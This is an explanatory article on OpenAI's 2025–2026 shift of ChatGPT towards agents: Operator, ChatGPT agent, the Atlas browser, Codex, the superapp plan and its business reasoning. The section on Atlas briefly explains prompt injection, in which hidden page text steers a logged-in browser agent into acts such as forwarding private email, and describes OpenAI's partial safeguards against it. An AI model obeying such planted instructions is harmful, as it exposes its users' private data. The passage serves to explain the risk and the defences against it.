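# OpenAI's shift of ChatGPT from chatbot to agent-based work tool

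## ChatGPT before June 2026 and its earlier agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a chatbot, a program that answers each message and then waits for the next. Since 2025 the company has been trying to make ChatGPT work as an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or other apps. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would rebuild the whole product around agents as a "superapp", one app that combines services usually offered separately. Fortune (2026), summarizing that report, said the plan was based on a conviction that the future of AI lies with agents that can book travel or manage a calendar.

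By then, OpenAI had built three products that could act on the web for users: Operator, ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser. It has since closed all three.

### One trip, booked two ways

Suppose that a woman in Manchester wants three nights in Lisbon in May, flight and hotel together, for under £500.

When she types that sentence into a chatbot, the program sends it, along with the earlier conversation, to a language model. The model writes a reply one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) and then stops. The reply may be a sensible plan, and it may include current prices if the chatbot can search the web. Nothing more happens until she types again. If she opens the airline's site and finds that the cheap fare has gone, she has to report this to the chatbot to get a second plan. She still has to fill in all the forms and make the payments.

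An agent takes the same sentence as a goal and works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. Software around the model sends it a screenshot of the browser. The model writes out its reasoning about the next step (for example, that the departure field is empty and should be filled in first) and issues a command to click, type or scroll. The software carries out the command and takes a new screenshot. If the calendar has opened on the wrong month, the model can see that in the new screenshot and correct it on the next round. The loop continues until the model judges that the task is finished or that it needs the person, for instance to enter her card number on the airline's site.

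Long chains of steps are hard to get right. If the Lisbon booking takes forty steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, the whole booking succeeds only about 45% of the time (0.98 to the power of 40). At 99.5% a step, the figure is 82%. An agent that checks the screen after every click can do better than this, because it can undo some of its mistakes. But an agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a chatbot's, since a bad click can buy the wrong ticket, not just waste a minute of reading.

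### Who used ChatGPT, and for what

In early 2026 the great majority of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (27 February 2026), which also announced $110 billion of new investment, reported more than 900 million weekly active users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. That is roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users.

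OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 910 million, according to Palazzolo and Drew in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*. Later in 2026, OpenAI announced that "our models" reach a billion active users, CTV News reported, though that may not be the same count as weekly users of ChatGPT.

OpenAI released a study of ChatGPT usage in 2025, when the product had 700 million weekly users. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter issue *Qwen pilots new attention mechanisms*, the study found that about 70% of use was unrelated to work, and that this share was growing. Practical guidance, information seeking and help with writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Even educated professionals used ChatGPT more for advice than to have it do tasks for them. So an agent inside ChatGPT had to win over people who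 had come for something else. OpenAI also offered its first agents only to the small minority of users who paid.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, only to Americans on its $200-a-month Pro plan, and described it as one of its first agents. Sam Altman, the chief executive, defined agents in the launch video as "AI systems that can do work for you independently", according to *Introducing Operator* by the developer Simon Willison (2025). Willison also noted that the interface closely resembled one that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had demonstrated the previous October.

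Operator had its own browser, which ran on remote servers while the user watched. The model behind it, Computer-Using Agent, worked from the raw pixels of the screen with a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI argued that this design made the agent more general. Programs normally exchange data through an API, a connection that somebody has to build for the purpose. A model that can operate buttons and menus does not need one, so in principle it can use any website that a person can.

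Operator still needed the user for sensitive steps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent would hand the browser back to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and it was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. It refused bank transactions and required the user to supervise it on email sites. For the trip to Lisbon, Operator might have filled the basket, but the traveller would still have had to log in, check the dates and pay.

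How well did it work? OpenAI was fairly candid about this. On OSWorld, a test of general computer tasks, the model succeeded 38.1% of the time, against 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses imitation shops, forums and similar sites, it managed 58.1% against 78.2%. It reached 87% on WebVoyager, a test on live websites where most of the tasks are relatively simple. More telling than any of these is a set of everyday requests that OpenAI gave Operator ten times each:

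| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Put seven groceries on a list in Todoist, a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Check a shop's deal on a brand of soda, and whether the drink is gluten-free | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall for 150 people, with exact hours and a hint to use the site's filters | 8 |
| Find the same hall without those hints | 3 |
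| Find a townhouse in Seattle by size, price and energy efficiency | 3 |
| Type and format a text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, and OpenAI picked the tasks to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, but the results still point to a problem for the product. Operator was dependable at chores that take a person two minutes, but it mostly failed at the house search, the kind of job that takes an evening and that someone might pay to hand over. The concert hall task is in a way a bigger problem, because Operator's success depended on the user knowing how the website worked, and a user who knows that has less need of an agent.

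Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) made a similar complaint based only on the demonstrations, saying that every task shown was already easy to do without an agent, or even without AI. OpenAI itself listed calendars and slideshows among Operator's weaknesses.

Operator lasted about six months as a separate product. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT and announced that the Operator site would close.

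### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI developed ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, after observing that many Operator requests were research questions. These were better suited to deep research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes up the findings. But deep research could not click through a site or get past a login. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a single system that combined Operator and deep research.

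A subscriber picked "agent mode" from a menu in an ordinary conversation and described a job. OpenAI's examples included planning and booking a whole travel itinerary. The model then worked on its own virtual computer, using the visual browser inherited from Operator, a faster text-only browser, and a terminal for running commands and code. It could also draw on connected accounts such as Gmail. Because the tools shared this computer, the agent could, for example, download a spreadsheet through the browser, edit it in the terminal and open the result to check it. The user could interrupt or change the instructions at any point, or leave and wait for a phone notification.

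The additional tools let the agent do much more than use a browser. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing real-world spreadsheets, it scored 45.5% when it could edit the files directly, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. On an internal OpenAI test of professional tasks, expert judges rated its work as equal to or better than a skilled human's in roughly half the cases. OpenAI warned that the agent "can still make mistakes" and that its slides could look rudimentary.

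Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi of The Information reported in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the product peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch but had fewer than one million a few months later. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The usage figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, so they deserve some caution, but they are the most specific published.

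Four million users was about 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT and about 0.6% of the 680 million who used it each week. According to The Information, OpenAI's internal goal was for 10% of weekly active users to use the agent. If that meant all users, the goal was out of reach while the agent was limited to paying subscribers, who made up only 5% of weekly users.

The Information's source explained that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some subscribers never learned that it existed, and that slowness, unreliability and security problems were also factors. It lists the name as another problem. ChatGPT could already search the web and run code in an ordinary reply, so people could learn little about what was new from a separate item labelled "agent".

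Ignorance of the product can explain why 31 million subscribers never tried it in its best week, but not why three million or more tried it and stopped. Those users had found the menu item, and either they ran out of jobs to give it or they did not like the results. Operator's trial results make the second possibility easy to believe, although the 2025 agent was a stronger system. Most paying users also got only 40 agent messages a month, little more than one a day, which may have been too few to build a habit.

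OpenAI was not alone in this. Google reorganised the team behind its browser agent, Project Mariner, and The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* describes an industry turning from browser agents to coding tools. For a time, OpenAI focused on narrower agents whose purpose was easy to understand, such as a product research agent for shoppers.

ChatGPT agent is no longer available. OpenAI's help page for it, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs people to ChatGPT Work, the agent for office tasks that OpenAI released in July 2026. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one subscriber complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but did not let a person take over the browser to log in, as agent mode had.

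### Atlas

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser for Mac with ChatGPT built in. Operator and ChatGPT agent worked on a remote machine that users had to access separately, whereas Atlas made ChatGPT available on the pages users were already browsing. It was open to both free users and subscribers.

Much of ChatGPT Atlas was still a chatbot, but users could ask it about the page on the screen without copying anything across. An optional feature called browser memories stored details from the sites they visited so that they could ask about them later. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives the example of asking for a summary of all the job advertisements viewed the week before. Agent mode, which was available only to paying customers, could also open tabs and click in the user's own browser, where they might already be logged in to shops and email.

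Those logins made the agent more useful but more dangerous. The main worry was prompt injection, in which text hidden in a page, file or message is meant to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions. An agent in a logged-in browser that followed such text might forward private email, whereas a chatbot would only give a strange answer. OpenAI therefore barred the Atlas agent from downloading files, running code in the browser or reaching other apps on the computer. It made the agent pause on financial sites unless the user was watching, and it offered a logged-out mode. It also admitted that these safeguards would not stop every attack.

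These restrictions limited the agent's usefulness for office work, since it could not download files or use other programs. It also had trouble with persistence. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026) record a change in February 2026 to reduce the agent's "laziness" on tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails.

OpenAI announced the end of its Atlas browser on 9 July 2026, the day it released a new ChatGPT desktop app with a browser built in. Hall's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* reports that James Sun of OpenAI gave 9 August as the "current targeted date" for the shutdown. OpenAI's notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, gave the same date and told them to export their bookmarks before then. It directed them to the desktop app, which could handle downloads, or to a Chrome extension.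 A later OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms the end of the browser, which had lasted less than ten months.

### From the "code red" to one desktop app

Between the launch of Atlas and its closure, OpenAI changed its mind about priorities twice.

On 1 December 2025, as Google's Gemini was catching up in users, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) lists autonomous agents and advertising among the projects Altman wanted to delay. According to Android Authority, he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, better personalised and able to answer a wider range of questions.

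By March 2026, OpenAI's executives were concerned about competition from Anthropic, which had made far fewer products and had won business customers with agents for coding and office work. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" at a company-wide meeting and told staff that they could not afford to be "distracted by side quests". The Wall Street Journal reported the meeting, and The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) recounts it along with complaints from current and former employees. In 2025 OpenAI had launched a video app, a browser and shopping features, and had begun work on a hardware device, an approach Altman had likened to betting on a series of startups. Employees said that teams lost computing power to one another at short notice and that the strategy was hard to follow.

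On 19 March, OpenAI confirmed another report in the Journal, by Berber Jin, that it would combine three desktop products, ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding agent Codex, into one. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is building a desktop ‘superapp’ for macOS* quotes Jin's account that the merger would simplify things for users and keep the company focused on engineers and businesses. *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (Méndez and Dey, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took temporary charge of the product overhaul, while Simo was to lead the sales effort. In a note to employees, Simo wrote that fragmentation had slowed the company down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted.

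ChatGPT agent failed because people did not know what to use it for, and reorganizing three apps would not by itself have fixed that. Codex gave OpenAI a better starting point because programmers already had a use for it. Confirming the Journal's report in a post on X, Simo said a company should double down on a new bet once it starts to work, as Codex had. The plan covered only desktop software, but by June, according to Fortune, the redesign had spread to ChatGPT's website and phone app.

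## The June 2026 report: what OpenAI planned and why

On 7 June 2026, the Financial Times published Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI plots biggest ChatGPT overhaul since launch*, which made public the plan to rebuild ChatGPT's website and phone app. Criddle drew on more than a dozen current and former employees, most of them unnamed, and quoted three by name: Thibault Sottiaux, who led OpenAI's core product and platform; Alex Embiricos, its head of enterprise product; and Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who had become a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital. Reuters could not immediately verify the article, and OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions.

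OpenAI had already described the core of the plan in a funding announcement on 31 March, which outlined a superapp that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing in an "agent-first experience". Criddle's article added details of the redesign, some figures on who was paying, and a description of the mood inside the company.

Criddle quoted one senior employee as saying "Chat is dead", straight after a sentence about a growing conviction at OpenAI that agents, not chatbots, are the future of AI. She gave no name, job title or context for the remark. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Chat is dead*, took the speaker to be a current employee, which fits her wording.

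The two current executives who spoke on the record were less dramatic. Sottiaux promised "your own personal agent" for work and private life, which people could reach by phone, on a computer or by talking to it in the car. Embiricos expected that once artificial general intelligence exists, there would probably be "a single entity that I can talk to". Both men described something that people would still talk to. Later in June, Sottiaux told Fortune that the goal was one agent for everything from answering quick questions to booking a complicated trip or building an app to help a child with trigonometry. Chatbots answer quick questions, so Sottiaux, who was in charge of the product, evidently meant to keep that function.

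### How one remark became a company declaration

Criddle's own headline did not contain the phrase "chat is dead." Ars Technica republished her article a day later as *Chat is dead* (2026), with the words in quotation marks but not attributed to anyone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s planned ‘superapp’ gets closer as one employee says ‘chat is dead’* (2026) was more careful than most, since it attributed the phrase to one employee.

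Other headline writers attributed the employee's remark to OpenAI as a whole, as in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT*. Both articles correctly attribute it to one senior employee in the text. Chicharro's (2026) Spanish headline was *OpenAI mata el chat de ChatGPT* ("OpenAI kills ChatGPT's chat"). The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI plans to overhaul ChatGPT into 'super app' in upcoming update* had a separate title for sharing on social media, "'ChatGPT is dead'", a quotation that appears nowhere in Criddle's article. It also makes a different claim, since a company can move beyond a chat interface and keep the product.

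Battelle Media's *Wait, Chat Is Dead?* (2026) also calls the speaker a senior executive rather than a senior employee, and says the company "has decided" that chat is dead.

Somebody at OpenAI might have said it and meant it, because the company's own researchers rely heavily on agents. Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* that by mid-August they were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. To people who work like that, typing a question and reading the answer may well feel outdated. Their experience is a poor guide to how ChatGPT's users behave, since most of those users' conversations had nothing to do with work when OpenAI studied them in 2025.

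### The planned redesign

OpenAI planned to start with the ChatGPT website and phone app, within weeks. New prompts and features would steer people towards coding tools, image creation and partner apps (other companies' services used inside ChatGPT, such as Canva for design and Booking.com for travel). Later, OpenAI would remove these prompts and features, betting that its models could by then work out what a person wanted.

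In the first stage, the traveller from Manchester who wants three nights in Lisbon might press a Booking.com button beside her conversation. In the second, she would type her request as before, and the model would infer whether she wanted advice or a booking. Getting advice when she wanted a booking would be annoying, and a booking she didn't want could be expensive.

The prompts in Criddle's article are the suggestions that OpenAI was adding to the screen. Gizmodo's *‘Chat Is Dead’* interpreted the second stage as a plan to do away with prompts altogether, meaning the messages that users type, but nobody in Criddle's article proposes that people stop typing.

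*Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet*, a profile of Sottiaux, describes the project as turning Codex into a general-purpose agent and then merging it into ChatGPT. Codex would then do most of the work. To carry out a request, it might write code, call another company's software or browse the web, and the user would see none of this. The team was small. Sottiaux would not give its size, but about 40 people had worked on Codex two months earlier.

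The same profile explains why OpenAI needed partners. WeChat and Alipay became superapps in China by building much of the payment and information infrastructure that people there rely on. Americans already have Gmail, credit cards and Venmo, so OpenAI has to connect to services that other companies own. Those companies had been slow to help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 300 partner apps in March, but that they were hard to find and partners had limited what the apps could do. New buttons can make the apps easier to find, but a partner that prefers to keep customers on its own site can still limit its app.

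### The reorganisation under Brockman

OpenAI had already rearranged its management to suit the plan before the article appeared. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman took over the product organisation in early April, when Fidji Simo went on medical leave. OpenAI made the arrangement permanent on 15 May. Brockman told staff in a memo that the year's product strategy was to go all-in on agents, according to The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI would merge ChatGPT and Codex into "one unified agentic experience for all". This memo is much better evidence of the company's position than the anonymous remark.

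The Next Web describes four divisions under Brockman. Sottiaux, who had built up Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, took over the core product for consumers, businesses and developers, including ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth, moved to another role. Sottiaux's appointment suited the plan to build on Codex, but it also meant he had to learn what people with no interest in software want from ChatGPT.

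Several senior people left in the same year, for different reasons. Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who had moved to a science project, and Bill Peebles, who ran the Sora video team, announced their departures on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). OpenAI had said a few weeks earlier that it would discontinue Sora. Simo became a part-time adviser in July because a chronic illness had worsened during her leave, according to Stanciuc's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (2026).

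In August, Brockman phoned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending. She had been in the job for only eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, which reported the call. More than a dozen executives left between January and the end of August, according to 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026). Simo and Dresser had been two of the superapp's main advocates, so the people who finished it were mostly not those who had first argued for it.

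### Are agents worth more to users?

Criddle's article gives five reasons for the overhaul. OpenAI's executives believed that agents would be worth more to users than chat, and they saw free chat as a way to lead people to paid products. Business customers brought in a large and growing share of revenue. The company wanted to go public and needed a path to profit. Anthropic was also growing fast. Only the first reason concerns what users want, and the others partly depend on it, because people will not keep paying for something they do not value.

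The best evidence for OpenAI's plan in June was Codex, which had passed five million weekly users. Most Codex users paid, according to people familiar with the matter, whereas most ChatGPT users did not. But programmers know which jobs to hand over to an agent, which users of ChatGPT agent had not known in 2025. We therefore can't infer much from Codex's success with programmers about someone who opens ChatGPT for a recipe.

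Sottiaux said Operator and ChatGPT agent failed because they came "too early". He argued that the models were not reliable enough and that OpenAI had to restrict them heavily. This is consistent with Operator's poor results on longer tasks, but it leaves out the other problem, that people did not know what to ask for. To address that, Sottiaux proposed starting with something small, letting people gain confidence and hoping they would teach their friends and families. ChatGPT itself would act "almost as a mentor". That is a sensible way to introduce a new habit, but in June OpenAI had little evidence that it would work.

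By October, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of a long report by Dan Shipper of the technology publication Every. That is eight times as many as Codex had in June and ten times as many as ChatGPT agent had at its peak. The executives were right that many people would use an agent every week, but after four months these users were still only about 4% of the more than one billion people who, by Friar's account in September, used OpenAI's products each week. OpenAI's internal goal for ChatGPT agent had been 10% of weekly users.

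### From free chat to paid products

OpenAI made this argument in its March announcement, where it called its consumer scale "the front door for enterprise usage". Consumer use can lead to paid use in two ways. A person with a free account may want more and subscribe, or someone who knows ChatGPT from home may ask for it at work, and then the employer pays. Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, emphasized the second and told business customers that their staff already knew how to use ChatGPT, which makes it easier to introduce.

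The first route was appealing because ChatGPT had so many users who could still subscribe. Of its 900 million weekly users, about 850 million had no consumer subscription. If 1% of them signed up, OpenAI would add 8.5 million subscribers to its existing 50 million, an increase of 17%.

However, those 850 million people had already had several years to subscribe, and it is still uncertain whether agents would change their minds. Friar cites some encouraging evidence. In an OpenAI study, people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. She does not say how the study treated people who stopped using ChatGPT. If it left them out, the average would rise even if nobody's habits changed, because light users are probably the most likely to leave.

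As for the second route, familiarity surely helps win business customers, but Anthropic won them with a far smaller audience than ChatGPT's. Most employees know from home how to ask a chatbot for advice, but they would still have to learn to hand whole tasks to agents, as the employees described in Dresser's note do.

### What business customers pay

The 2 million businesses that used OpenAI's products in June brought in roughly 40% of its revenue. In March OpenAI put its total revenue at $2 billion a month. Based on those figures, businesses brought in about $800 million a month, or $400 each, and consumers brought in $1.2 billion, or $24 per subscriber ($1.33 per weekly user). These estimates are rough, partly because the figures are a few months apart. They also don't show whether an office worker brings in more than a subscriber at home, because one business may have three employees and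 another 30,000.

Pricing also gives OpenAI a reason to prefer customers who give its agents long jobs. Gizmodo points out that many employers pay for Codex by the token, so revenue rises with the amount of work the agents do. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays the same however much she uses the service, at least until she reaches her limit.

In March, OpenAI published a forecast that the business share would rise from 40% to 50% by the end of 2026, and Dresser repeated it in April. That ten-point gain would require business to grow by more than 10%, and how much more depends on how the consumer side changes.

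Suppose total revenue in June is 100, with 40 from businesses and 60 from consumers. For businesses to supply half of the total, their revenue must equal consumer revenue. If consumer revenue stays at 60, business revenue must grow by 50%, to 60. If consumer revenue grows by 20%, to 72, business revenue must grow by 80%, also to 72. In general, if consumer revenue grows by a fraction *g*, business revenue must grow by 1.5 × (1 + *g*) − 1.

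| Change in consumer revenue | Consumer revenue at year-end | Business revenue needed | Growth in business revenue | Change in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third | 40 | 40 | none | −20% |
| Stays flat | 60 | 60 | 50% | +20% |
| Grows by 20% | 72 | 72 | 80% | +44% |
| Grows by 50% | 90 | 90 | 125% | +80% |

In early June, about seven months of the year remained. Growing 50% in that time would require growth of about 6% a month, and growing 80% would require nearly 9%. Those rates are demanding for a business that already takes in $800 million a month, but not absurd in this industry.

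The top row of the table shows that OpenAI could reach an even split between business and consumer revenue without selling anything more to businesses, if it lost a third of its consumer revenue. A rising business share is therefore good news only if total revenue rises too. The share had not visibly moved that spring. OpenAI put it at "more than 40%" in March and Criddle put it at roughly 40% in June, though both figures are rounded and could hide a change of a few points in either direction.

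### The stock market listing

OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Criddle reported that it planned to list its shares that year. But according to Reuters, Sam Altman had said that the company was not focused on the timing and would go public when it made sense. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the target later moved to 2027.

In February, OpenAI told investors it expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Its revenue in March was running at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and would have to grow by about 85% a year for four years to reach $280 billion. Consumer subscriptions alone seem unlikely to produce that growth, since only about one user in eighteen had one.

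The listing is a good explanation for why OpenAI wanted new revenue soon, but a weaker one for why it chose agents. The Financial Times refers to "higher-margin products" in its subheading, but neither the article nor OpenAI's March announcement gives a profit margin for any product. An agent that works through forty steps runs the model many more times than a chatbot that replies once. Unless the price rises in proportion, OpenAI could sell many agent subscriptions and move further from profit.

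SiliconANGLE suggested that OpenAI also wanted to justify a valuation above a trillion dollars, which may be easier if investors see it as a "platform" with other companies' services running inside its app. This is speculation about its motives, but OpenAI did present the superapp to investors in those terms. It devoted the last part of its funding announcement to the project and called it "a distribution and deployment strategy".

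### Anthropic's growth

SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $47 billion in May and that its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. OpenAI's figures from March were $24 billion and $852 billion. The comparison is rough because the dates are two months apart and companies have some freedom in how they annualize monthly revenue, but these differences don't explain a revenue gap of nearly two to one. Anthropic also announced on 1 June that it had filed for its own listing, so investors would soon be able to compare the two companies directly.

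Of the five reasons, this one probably influenced the timing most. Siegler thought OpenAI had to change because it was losing business customers to Anthropic and users to Google. Google had just announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while ChatGPT still had fewer than the billion weekly users OpenAI had wanted by the end of 2025.

But Anthropic's success was with companies and programmers. It strengthens the case for selling agents to businesses but provides little evidence about whether they belong in an app that hundreds of millions of people use for free. OpenAI could have competed with Anthropic through a separate product for offices and left ChatGPT alone. It chose to put everything in one place because it thought its consumer audience was the advantage Anthropic could not copy. The decision to rebuild ChatGPT therefore rests on the front-door argument, which had less evidence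 than the argument about business revenue.

### First reactions

Siegler mainly worried that OpenAI would spoil something people liked. He wrote that ChatGPT had become to AI what Kleenex is to tissues, and that a superapp aimed at offices "could certainly muddle the message" about what ChatGPT was for. He thought it would be "wild" to give up the chatbot market, but conceded that nothing else in Criddle's article suggested that chat was going away.

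OpenAI's Sottiaux wanted one agent that would still take quick questions. He preferred a series of small releases because, in such a fast-moving field, "you can't really afford to do a big splash and be wrong". Small releases lower the risk of a disaster, but the redesign would still add clutter, because its first stage was meant to put coding tools and partner apps in front of people who had not asked for them. Later figures don't show users leaving in large numbers. The Information reported that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users by late July.

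John Battelle's objection was about advertising. He wrote that OpenAI had said only two months earlier that its advertising revenue would pass $100 billion, and that most of the ads were supposed to appear in the chat window. He asked what would happen to them when an agent does the work and nobody is looking at the screen. He doubted that people would want an agent that advertisers could influence, and expected that they would rather pay for one that worked only for them.

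Little money was at stake in the short run. By March, OpenAI's advertising trial had reached a rate of just over $100 million a year, about 0.4% of revenue. Friar's September post shows that the company intended to keep both kinds of income, with advertising supporting free use and heavier users paying by subscription or by usage. She does not explain how an advertisement would work inside an agent, so Battelle's question remains unanswered.

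SiliconANGLE called the project "a packaging and revenue play" that introduced no important new abilities. Sottiaux more or less agreed about the abilities, saying that much of what ChatGPT's users would get was already in the Codex app. This may not count against the plan. ChatGPT agent could do a good deal in 2025, but some subscribers never found out it existed, so packaging is a large part of the problem with a product like that.

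Other commentators were tired of hearing about the plan. One headline was *OpenAI is still working on that 'super app'* (2026), and Siegler found little in Criddle's article that he did not already know. Gizmodo traced the talk back to OpenAI's developer event in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the desktop merger in March. *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) noted that The Information had reported on 3 June, four days before Criddle's article, that OpenAI would combine Codex and ChatGPT within weeks. A company preparing to sell shares has an interest in seeing the same promise in the news every few weeks, so readers had some reason to be suspicious.

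Each report added something new, so the suspicion goes too far if it treats them all as the same story. In March the Journal described a program for desktop computers, and in April Dresser described a tool for employees. It became clear only in June, as Gizmodo observed, that Dresser's tool would be ChatGPT itself, on the website and phones that everybody used. On 9 July, a little over a month after Criddle's article, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and a desktop app built on Codex.

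## Codex: a coding tool that other workers took up

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as an agent for programmers, who at first could run it only from a terminal. By June 2026, five million people were using it each week. OpenAI classed about a million of them as "knowledge workers", meaning people who work mostly with information but do not mainly program. These users were the company's best evidence that an agent could succeed with people who do not write software for a living.

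### How Codex fixes a program

Suppose a programmer at an online shop learns that some customers with vouchers pay a penny too much. She opens the shop's code folder and asks Codex to find the cause and fix it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains what happens next. Codex works in a loop, as Operator did, but the model mostly issues text commands and reads their output instead of clicking and looking at screenshots. Codex first sends the model her request and tells it which folder she is working in, what it may do without asking, and which tools it can use. The most important tool is the shell, which runs commands on the computer. Another tool lets the model write down a plan and update it as the work goes on.

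The model has not seen the shop's files, so it requests a command, perhaps a search for every file that mentions vouchers. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model might then read the file that calculates prices, write a short plan and change the line that rounds the discount. Next it runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that compare results with known correct answers. If a test fails because refunds depend on the same line, Codex sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes the programmer a message about what it did.

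One request can lead to hundreds of commands. Each makes the conversation longer, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

The programmer then reviews the work. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes a desktop app where she can see the agent's changes, comment on them or edit the code herself. By default, Codex can edit only the files in the folder she chose, and it must ask before running a command that needs the network. Bolin notes that these limits cover commands in Codex's own shell. Tools from other suppliers must enforce their own, which matters more once people connect Codex to their email and calendars.

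### Why the same loop suits office work

A charity's treasurer might have twelve monthly expense spreadsheets and need an annual report with a chart. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are largely structured text, which a program can read and change without Office. Codex can therefore write a script that collects the figures from all twelve files, draws the chart and fills in the report. It can write another to check that the monthly totals add up to the annual one. If somebody renamed a column in March, the totals will not match, and the model can look for the reason, much as it did when the shop's test failed.

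OpenAI summed up the idea in February as "everything is controlled by code". Operator would have had to open each spreadsheet and copy the figures by clicking, risking a mistake with every click. A script handles all twelve files in one step, and the treasurer can reuse it next year. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a comparison of people and agents across several occupations, found that agents wrote programs for almost everything, including administrative and design work that people did in ordinary office software.

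Office work usually lacks such tests. The shop's programmers had written down the correct prices, but no charity keeps a file that defines a correct annual report. A script can confirm that the totals add up, but it won't detect that somebody entered the Christmas party as staff training.

### From February to June 2026

OpenAI launched the Codex desktop app for Macs on 2 February and for Windows on 4 March. People could run several agents at once, each in its own conversation. They could also save instructions and scripts for a recurring job as a "skill", and OpenAI supplied ready-made skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and Word documents. Scheduled jobs could run in the background and leave their results in a queue for review. Willison (2026), in a post titled *Introducing the Codex app*, called the app solid, with a nice interface for what the terminal version could already do.

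The next big update came on 16 April. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) still addresses developers, but few of the main additions were specific to code. Codex gained computer use, the ability to operate other apps on a Mac by clicking and typing with its own cursor while the owner carried on working. It could also generate images, remember a person's preferences and resume a job days later without being prompted. OpenAI added more than 90 plugins, its name for bundles that connect Codex to other companies' services, including Microsoft's office programs. Codex could go through a person's Google Docs and Slack messages in the morning and suggest what to deal with first.

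Thibault Sottiaux, then head of Codex, told reporters, "We're building the super app out in the open", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. He said this release was for developers and a wider audience would come later. So OpenAI was testing the parts of a general office agent on programmers, who were used to reviewing an agent's work and probably more tolerant of flaws.

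Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February, according to figures from Sottiaux that 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI counted more than 3 million in mid-April and more than 5 million at the start of June. That June number was over six times as many as when the desktop app came out.

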